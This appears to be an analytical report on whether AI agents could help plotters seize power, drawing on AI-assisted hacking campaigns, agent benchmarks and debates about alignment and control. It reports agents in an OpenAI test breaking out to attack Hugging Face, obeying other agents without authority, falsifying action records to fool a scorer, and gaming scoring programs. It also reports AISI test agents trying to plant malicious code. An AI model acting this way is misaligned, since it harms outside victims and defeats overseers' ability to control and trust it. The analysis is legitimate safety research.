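Of the reported campaigns, the Russian one was most closely connected to the politics of a government under attack. Anthropic considers its attribution of the campaign consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the United States and Britain link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in bulk, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Agents helped at every stage, but a person made each targeting decision. When security products detected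 the group's software, agents altered it until it was no longer detected.

Anthropic's account has some outside support. Microsoft had reported in August that AI helped carry out a significant part of the same group's operations, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reports that a review by the security company TrendAI found no evidence of a Russian hacking campaign running entirely without human supervision.

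GTG-10007 is harder to classify because two of its operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university, although Anthropic calls it an espionage operation and says that some of the material it collected matched state intelligence priorities. Its agents gathered public documents on a schedule and searched for weaknesses in security products while the operators were away, but the operators became more involved when an intrusion began.

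### Criminals and a lone hacktivist

Some of the cases in which agents acted most autonomously have no known link to a state. In one, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic reports that agents did nearly all of the work. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who used agents to plan, build and run a campaign that captured thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours.

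Google said in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a CrowdStrike analyst still saw no evidence of one after the company's report. In mid-November, Google reported the first case in which attackers had used AI to find a weakness and exploit it without a human in the loop. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the system studied newly released security updates, worked out what they had fixed and attacked sites that had not installed them. The operator appeared to be interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Some of the operator's notes were in Russian, which does not establish a link to the Russian state.

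This automated one stage of an attack, and Google's findings do not show how often the system succeeded. AI-written attack code often fails. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed demonstrations that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, was less successful. The attacker stole data from a booking or payments business and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with variations on a single approach. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

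The case most relevant to a power grab involves one person, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029. In spring 2026, the hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen material included party donor and membership records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined this material with data from earlier leaks and published a search service that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name.

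One person had built what amounts to a list of political enemies. A faction that wanted such a list would once have needed several skilled hackers and someone to process the data, any of whom could have refused or exposed the plan. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

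Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions it found, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. Autonomy mainly reduces the labour and skill an operation needs, and this reduction is what matters to a small group of plotters.

### Laboratory networks and real ones

In AISI's simulation, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three to six out of ten attempts. This rate isn't directly comparable to the success rates of real campaigns, because AISI counts only complete control of one network as a success, while Vapor Panda could count access to a single useful mailbox. Real attackers can also move on when a target is too difficult.

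If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into each target, a spy agency that attacks 200 organisations can expect to get into ten of them, and may not care which ten. Plotters who need to read the messages of one particular army headquarters have only a 5% chance of getting in. A large campaign can therefore compromise many organisations using agents that would be of little use against a specific target.

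Human help also complicates the comparison. Operators of the real campaigns chose targets, supplied stolen data and corrected the agents' course, so the results measure what people and agents achieved together. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a separate attack on schools and universities in which people broke in by hand before installing an agent. The agent then took three to four days to reach the most powerful accounts on the network, Help Net Security reports. AISI also gives its agents access at the start, so neither case tests whether an agent can break in by itself.

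Attackers in real campaigns also often used weaker models. Anthropic found no use of its Mythos-class models in any of the cyber operations it disrupted, and Vapor Panda relied mostly on DeepSeek. Attackers might do better than these cases suggest if they could get access to the best models.

Invented findings do more harm to an attacker outside the laboratory. AISI counts the steps an agent completes, so a false claim of success does not raise its score. In a real intrusion, a false claim can lead the operator to waste hours or make a bad decision. For example, a general who acted on an invented message about a rival's loyalty might attack an ally.

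The largest difference from AISI's simulated networks is that real networks have defenders. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords at eight organisations and did not get in once. Automatic lockouts blocked almost 98% of this activity. Google says that current agent tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike also thinks organisations can still detect these attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock. But the reported intrusions include ministries, so defenders do not always act in time.

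Agents that work fast but are easy to detect suit some attackers better than others. An extortionist who has copied a company's files wants the company to know. A spy service loses its access if the victim notices, but it can deny involvement and try elsewhere. People plotting a power grab risk exposing the whole plot if they are detected. Such agents are therefore most useful to plotters when the victim cannot investigate, or when the plotters control the police who would investigate.

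### What access is worth to someone seeking power

Plotters can learn from private messages who would resist them and who is wavering, and may also find material for blackmail. An elected leader who wants to weaken an opposition party could use its donor records to pressure the people who fund it, or learn its legal strategy before a court case. Such targets are often easier to break into than a ministry, as the hacktivist's 14 successes suggest.

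AI can also reduce the number of people who see the stolen material. The Russian group's agents extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of data, which would take a team of analysts a long time to read. CrowdStrike thinks ARTEX probably lets one operator use more techniques against more targets than they could by hand, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). A leader might therefore need only one loyal operator instead of a whole department.

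Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002, but ARTEX works with many models, and Meyers said Vapor Panda may have run some of them on its own computers. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

There is less evidence about disruption, because the state-linked campaigns mostly stole information. ConnectWise itself took several cloud services offline for days as a precaution after the intrusion. In a criminal case, hackers claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers at the homes of an energy company's customers. Cutting off an election office or a parliament at a chosen hour would require much better timing than theft does, and none of these campaigns tested it.

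Even complete access to a government's computers would not give an intruder control of the state. With an administrator's password, they can read, delete or forge a general's messages, but soldiers who receive a forged order can telephone the general to check it. Forgery doesn't always require an intrusion. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who had produced fake communications from the country's defence ministry and gendarmerie. The company doesn't report that anyone obeyed them.

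A forged message could matter most in the first hours of a coup, when soldiers are trying to judge which side will win. A false announcement from a respected commander's real account might then serve the same purpose as a captured radio station. The deception has to last until enough people have committed themselves, and loyal commanders will try to expose it through every channel they still have.

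To govern, new rulers need tax officials, judges and police officers to work for them. These officials can refuse even if those rulers hold all their passwords, and locking them out of their computers would only stop the work sooner. A leader already in office has less need to capture these institutions from outside. An intrusion would help such a leader mainly by revealing which judge, legislator or officer is likely to resist, and the leader would still have to replace, frighten or win over that person.

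## Work and unauthorised actions by agents in real organisations

A leader who cannot win over or frighten enough officials might try to replace them with AI agents. The agents would have to complete whole assignments to a usable standard and do only what their superiors ordered. In tests of complete jobs, agents have improved quickly from a low level, but people still reject most of their work. Agents have also taken actions nobody ordered, as in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

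### Complete assignments

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

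When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. Part of the gain probably came from giving the newer agents larger budgets and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. Models released since then may do better.

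Official work would be harder in some respects than the projects in the index, which leaves out those that involve dealing directly with clients or take a long time to evaluate. No agent had to calm an angry taxpayer or keep a mayor's cooperation, for example. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a high score would not mean that agents could do everything a profession does. But early agents did succeed at a few kinds of work, including report writing and data retrieval, and government offices do a great deal of both.

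A leader could not use the length of officials' tasks to decide which officials to replace with agents. On the index, agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects take people longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to calculate time horizons from the index. This is further evidence against applying METR's software results to political work.

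The leader also could not easily use AI instead of people to inspect the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, about two-thirds of the work it passed was unacceptable.

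One project called for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then faked a good-looking picture with an image generator. An inspector could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so a ministry could use such a tool to choose between agents, but not to approve their work.

### Engineering without judgement

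AI research is a useful comparison for official work that has no set procedure, because experts can assess the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to answer it in a paper worthy of a leading conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

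The agents surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments themselves, and the researchers had to fix only one software fault for them. Kirgis et al. had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had begun with ideas much like those of the original authors, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. A separate AI reviewer rejected draft after draft and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications, but never tried a different approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model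 budget unspent.

An agent with this weakness would be a poor choice to manage a seizure of power. If regional governors were ignoring an unlawful decree, the agent might keep improving the decree's legal justification when it needed to change the plan.

The agents also failed to follow plain instructions as the work went on. They acknowledged rules on how long to explore and then ignored them, and both exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to the software condensing the record of a long job, which can cause an agent to lose earlier instructions. In one run, an agent carelessly saved an access credential among its project files. Such a mistake could expose a secret project.

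Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. But when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in similar ways, so a fault in the original software probably does not explain the failures. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits what the model can do in advanced AI research.

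### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in OpenAI's own research, humans intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

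OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure also doesn't show how long the interventions took or how many tasks would have failed without them. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, who probably understand agents better than almost anyone in a government ministry. The state-linked hackers whose campaigns Anthropic and CrowdStrike described also intervened at important decisions.

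Plotters would have to trust everyone who stepped in, but they might not need many such people. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of an agent's work is worth as much as an hour of an official's. At OpenAI's ratio, about 240 officials with agents could then do the work of 1,000 without them. The plotters would have fewer people to win over, but each refusal would stop about four times as much work.

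AI companies have reported larger benefits. Kirgis and colleagues cite two claims from the summer of 2026. Anthropic pointed to Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions as evidence that AI is helping to improve itself. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model.

Both claims are self-reported by companies that sell the agents they describe. A language model judged the success of Anthropic's sessions, and the Remote Labor Index shows how much an automated judge can overrate work. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention the weeks saved. OpenAI is more cautious in its September report, warning that research as a whole may not speed up as much as its measures of coding and experiments suggest, because other steps become bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still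 set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

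The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used an OpenAI model for free to analyse the records. The investigators had to leave much of this analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and they could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry and could remove confidential details from the report.

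Many of the agents involved had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents seldom gave up and instead looked for ways to fool the scoring program. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how it worked. They gained control of several of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

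The break-in was based on a mistake. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating, but they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days on the break-in, which OpenAI says did not improve their scores. The agents shared information, but this did not correct the error because they warned each other about the nonexistent check.

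The agents nevertheless organised themselves impressively. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and one coordinating agent issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents sometimes obstructed each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

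Plotters would find it very difficult to recruit 700 skilled hackers in less than a week, let alone keep the project secret. These agents organised themselves without a human manager. A group that could direct such an effort would have a workforce much larger than its membership. But OpenAI had not directed this one, and the agents' behaviour gives little reason to think plotters could have directed it reliably.

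### Whose orders the agents followed

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task or unethical, but they usually joined anyway. Of 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, more than 90% took part. METR attributes this to the agents' belief that the group's research would be useful and their general inclination to help other agents.

Some agents accepted orders from other agents that had no authority over them. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

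A human official who receives an irregular order can telephone a superior, or at least recognise that the sender has no right to give it. If a leader replaced officials who might refuse orders with agents like these, the government would be vulnerable to any opponent who could get a convincing message to the agents, because they might obey it.

Other agents refused. Some left the message board after recognising what the group was doing, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These agents were a minority, which limits any reassurance for people who worry about power grabs. Plotters could find that identical agents with similar instructions respond to the same project by joining it, leaving it or sabotaging it.

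Plotters might also struggle to find out afterwards what their agents had done. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had made its recorded actions differ from its real ones. The alterations METR found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out having missed larger alterations. A ministry that rewarded agents based on their own activity records would give them a similar incentive to falsify those records.

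### Who noticed

OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the responders did not know how significant those earlier observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI began its investigation only after a security alert on 19 July.

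Hugging Face noticed much sooner. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after the main attack began, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its involvement on 21 July.

Plotters in OpenAI's position would not have known that their agents had attacked an outside organisation, and the victim would have called the police before the plotters understood what had happened. Investigators would then have had tens of thousands of written messages and the agents' reasoning to read, which is far more evidence than people leave when they plot in private conversations.

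### Tests with safeguards removed

Later the same month, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in tests at the UK AI Security Institute, across ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and contacted its maintainer.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI is unsure how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it believed they were part of the exercise, it misunderstood its situation and did not knowingly attack a stranger. For someone plotting a power grab, an agent that contacts the wrong person would be a problem in either case.

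Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI.

None of these incidents shows how often agents disobey in ordinary office work. The agents had been told to solve hacking problems, so breaking into things was close to their assigned job. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes AISI's conditions as deliberately permissive, with internet access and without the usual filters against misuse. OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards to test what its models could do. When it later added the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this type of test could fall more than a hundredfold.

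OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of agents' written reasoning for these tests either. It estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate in hindsight, after studying the attack in detail. Still, commercial agents with normal safeguards are probably much better behaved than those in the July tests. The failures in everyday use that Rabanser and colleagues list, such as a deleted database and an unconfirmed purchase, were also much smaller.

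Plotters might not benefit from these safeguards. If they ran an open-weight model to avoid a developer's monitoring, they would have to build and operate the safeguards themselves. If they also weakened the model's refusals so it would help them hack opponents, their agents would work under conditions closer to the July tests than to normal commercial use.

Even a low rate of disobedience adds up in a large administration. If an agent exceeds its orders in one task out of 10,000, a ministry that gives its agents 2,000 tasks a day should expect about one unauthorised action every working week. Most of these actions might be harmless. Human officials break rules too, but they usually know which mistakes would ruin them, and most are afraid of punishment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often carried on after recognising that they were out of bounds.

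Somebody would therefore have to watch the agents and be able to stop them quickly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It hopes to automate these shutdowns eventually. Until then, a government that adopted the same rule would give a few technicians the power to halt parts of the administration. A leader who had replaced thousands of officials with agents would still need those technicians to be loyal.

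## Competing readings of the evidence

A leader who runs a government with AI agents and a few loyal technicians depends on far fewer people than one who needs thousands of loyal officials. Specialists who accept the same reliability measurements disagree about whether the people such a leader still needs could stop a power grab, and about how long the leader will need them.

### Unreliability as a safeguard

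Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case that AI will change society gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe a "capability-reliability gap" between what a system can do and what people can depend on it to do. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, improved them with data from real roads. Because errors could kill people, they had to expand testing cautiously, and the process took over two decades. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

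Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and expect people to spend more of their working time instructing and supervising it. Few mistakes have more serious consequences than those made during a coup. If plotters were as cautious as hospitals, they would use AI for drafts and research but keep people in every role where an error could expose the plot, and any of those people could refuse to continue.

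Applying the argument to power grabs is an inference. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Much of what slows adoption in their account wouldn't slow plotters. For example, the self-driving company Cruise fell behind a rival partly because it lost its licence, but plotters wouldn't depend on a licence.

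In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the two researchers also limit their own argument. They give slow adoption as their reason for expecting gradual effects on jobs, not as their reason for thinking society can cope with misuse. An attacker can do harm without first reorganising an institution. For example, the hacktivist who published a searchable list of a political movement's supporters did not need to redesign any workflows. Slow adoption is a better guide to what would happen if a leader tried to run a tax office with AI, because much of what its officials know is unwritten.

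People who remain involved may do little to restrain a power grab, either. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an organisation can have a person approve every AI decision for long, because this removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the reviewer starts approving decisions without really checking them, or the organisation loses to competitors that skip the review. A clerk who approves 500 arrest warrants in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. The plotters still need the clerk to cooperate, but the clerk has little chance to notice what is wrong with a warrant.

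### Plots that tolerate errors

Plotters may not need dependable AI if they give it only work that tolerates mistakes. They can discard bad propaganda, test a stolen password by using it, and repeat a failed break-in. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change, accept part of this argument. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Both sides think AI will be reliable enough to be useful wherever a person can reasonably verify the work.

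Unreliable AI can also help people find their own mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor call it very helpful for this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), giving the example of a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion. Plotters could likewise ask AI for objections to a plan they had written themselves and ignore the bad ones. An essay from the publisher O'Reilly largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but expresses more concern about scale, because AI lets people do more, and faster, than before.

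The strongest argument for this view is that replacing people with AI makes a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. A plot with 50 members would stay secret 36% of the time, and one with ten members 82% of the time. An AI system that replaced 40 of the 50 members would therefore more than double the chance of secrecy, even if it could do no critical task dependably.

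But plotters can't choose freely which members to replace. AI most easily replaces writers, translators and analysts, and careful plotters might never have told them what their work was for, though they would have to tell the commanders. If 40 of the 50 members are commanders and AI replaces only the other ten, the chance that the plot stays secret rises only from 36% to 45%.

The plotters' opponents can use AI too. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention that, for years, automated tools anyone could download have found software flaws faster than people can. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. The two researchers expect AI to do more harm to poorly defended organisations, such as small government agencies.

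An elected leader who is dismantling checks on power often controls the bodies that would pay for such defences or investigate an attack. The leader also has time to retry failed attempts and an ongoing need for propaganda and monitoring. Work that tolerates errors is therefore much more useful to such a leader than to officers planning a coup for a single morning.

### Present scores and later systems

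One could also accept every failure in the 2024–2026 tests as real and still think they matter little, because the threat that Davidson and colleagues describe comes from later systems. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, though she would still worry about a moderate concentration within the historical range.

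*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make current judgements about AI's limits irrelevant.

METR's data allow a rough estimate of how soon present limits might disappear. In May 2026, the best measured 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. Reaching 40 hours, a normal working week, would take about 3.7 doublings (log₂(40/3.1)). The table shows how long that would take from May 2026 at two estimated growth rates, and how the wait changes with a harder goal.

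| Goal | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40-hour software task, 80% success | 15 months (2027) | 26 months (2028) |
| 40-hour software task, 99% success | 37 months (2029) | 64 months (2031) |
| 40-hour political task, 80% success, if political horizons are a hundredth as long | 41 months (2029) | 72 months (2032) |

Only the first row starts from a measurement. If the true 80% horizon is twice METR's estimate, as some reasonable curves suggest, the wait is shorter by one doubling time.

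The second row starts from a 99% horizon of about four minutes, which is inferred from METR's type of curve for the same model rather than measured. Hamilton's curve would add more than four doublings. The row also assumes that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 80% one. The Princeton study gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. On METR's type of curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 80% would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 54 minutes.

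The hundredfold gap in the last row is invented. If the time a person needs for a political task is a poor predictor of how hard the task is for AI, then we can't use any number of doublings in AI's time horizon on software tasks to predict when AI will be able to plan a coup.

Given the extrapolation, it would be unwise to expect the 2026 scores to stay reassuring. Agents may soon complete week-long software tasks most of the time, and plotters could use them for network attacks. But whether agents' political skill will also grow is a separate dispute.

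Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in these tasks is unavoidable, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. Coup planners need both abilities, since they must predict how soldiers will react and persuade some of them to take a grave risk.

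Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their *guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their claim is about trained teams with computers and good data, not unaided brains.

Later experiments tested part of the prediction about persuasion. AI changed opinions more than elite debaters did, and raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. But people lost nothing by changing their opinions, and the donors gave up at most £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people could give away a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. No experiment has come close to testing whether AI can persuade someone to risk prison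 or death, as a colonel would by joining a coup.

People who worry mainly about later systems still need measurements of the current ones. Davidson and colleagues want protections in place before AI can meaningfully assist with a coup, which requires noticing when that point is near. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower effects, planned in their guide to turn their agent tests into an early warning system for such thresholds. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

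### Whether a coup requires aligned AI

Alignment means making AI behave as people intend. One argument holds that an AI-enabled coup requires successful alignment, because a would-be dictator can't seize power with systems that do something else. Both sides of the Asterisk statement agree that alignment is unsolved and tests often miss misalignment. If the argument were right, the unauthorised attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would be partly good news.

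The argument conflates two kinds of alignment. AI that obeys whoever operates it would help a dictator, and plotters need only this obedience, and only from the systems they use. AI that reliably follows the law would refuse to help, so success in building it would make a coup harder.

Davidson and colleagues think a coup could succeed for a while with AI systems that only appeared loyal, so plotters may not need systems that actually obey them.

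When Davidson summarised the report online in 2025, readers debated what a successful coup would show about alignment. One reader thought that coup leaders would have to trust their AI, which would give a disloyal AI an easy opportunity to take over. If the AI handed power to the leader anyway, the reader thought, alignment had probably gone well.

Another participant thought this was weak evidence, because an AI with its own aims might find a human ruler useful during the coup and for some time afterward, while it gathered more power. The first participant agreed that this was possible, and wondered whether to call it a human or an AI takeover if the ruler only believed he was in charge. It might be years before the ruler or the public could tell the difference.

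This exchange concerned AI far more capable than any that exists. With weaker systems, the more practical problem is how long obedience has to last, because agents that are obedient enough to carry out a coup could be far too unreliable to keep its leaders in power. Suppose a group of agents has a 0.1% chance each day of a disastrous act of disobedience. The group would get through a three-day coup without one 99.7% of the time, but through ten years of government only 2.6% of the time.

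The calculation leaves out some advantages of being in office. New rulers can retrain a faulty system, restrict what it controls or bring back human officials. During a coup, there is no time for repairs, and the agents face conditions that nobody could fully rehearse. The daily risk might therefore be much higher during those three days than afterwards.

The calculation also assumes that disobedience is accidental and equally likely every day. An AI that was hiding its aims might behave perfectly throughout the coup and wait for a better moment, so its good conduct in the first week would be weak evidence of how it would behave in the tenth year.

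Plotters might try to control AI they couldn't fully trust. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't look especially hard. The methods they recommend include restricting each system's access, monitoring its activity and using simpler systems to oversee more capable ones. But plotters who used these controls would have to trust the people who run them.

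An AI-enabled coup thus requires only systems that obey for the length of one operation, or plotters who wrongly expect them to, rather than a general solution to alignment. A ruler who wants to govern for decades without human helpers needs much more dependable obedience, and nothing in the evidence from 2026 suggests that anyone could supply it.

### Whether the tests apply to politics

Some of the evidence may have very little bearing on power grabs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles skilled professional work. Sorting legal requests by subject has clear right answers, whereas good lawyers can disagree about the strategy behind a court filing. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but that score is weak evidence of whether it can practise law.

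A plan for taking power is even harder to grade, and AI can't learn politics by playing itself millions of times, as it did with chess. Learning how societies work often requires experiments on people or organisations, and the harm they can do to society limits how fast anyone can run them.

Experience also can't establish high reliability when the events are rare. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs to see 299 successes in a row. At the same confidence level, ten successes in a row are consistent with a true rate as low as 74%. Few people have ever run even ten coups, and each coup tests something slightly different.

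This objection is convincing for planning a seizure of power or judging an officer's loyalty, but it doesn't apply to all the work in a power grab. Old case files could easily supply 299 trials. Writing posts, sorting messages and attacking networks happen often enough for people to count failures.

For one-off political work, poor results in easy conditions are more informative than good ones. The research agents that forgot a page limit when nobody was interfering would probably be no better at following complicated orders while opponents tried to mislead them. A success without opponents doesn't show how an agent would do against them. But a failure can understate an agent's ability if the test gave it too small a budget or unsuitable software.

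Narayanan and Kapoor think the only sure way to measure an AI application's usefulness is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. For political planning, the nearest safe equivalent might be a crisis exercise in which experienced officials play both sides, with and without AI. Even this would not test the hardest part, which is how people act when they are risking their lives or careers.

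Plotters also lack good evidence of AI's political ability. A cautious general might refuse to rely on a planning agent that nobody could test, but a reckless one might act on its confident answer. The resulting coup could kill people even if it failed. The weak evidence is therefore a better reason to doubt that a coup would succeed than to doubt that someone would attempt one.

### Where the disagreement lies

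The two camps in the Asterisk statement disagree less about the next few years than their reputations suggest. Both think AI will remain a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best people can, and that things would not be normal if such AI arrived within a decade. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Both camps also think that in 2029 AI might still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris and might be unfit for uses that demand very high assurance.

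*AI 2027* predicts that AI progress will speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect the outside world to keep limiting progress, because systems have to learn from real use and organisations have to adapt to them.

People's views of AI and power grabs also depend on why they think plotters fail. If plotters fail mainly because they lack skilled labour and good plans, more capable AI helps them directly. If they fail because other people won't join them, AI helps only when it replaces those people or changes what they expect each other to do. Singh's account of coups supports the second explanation as long as soldiers are human. A leader already in office is more likely to be short of labour, since governments often have powers they lack the staff to use.

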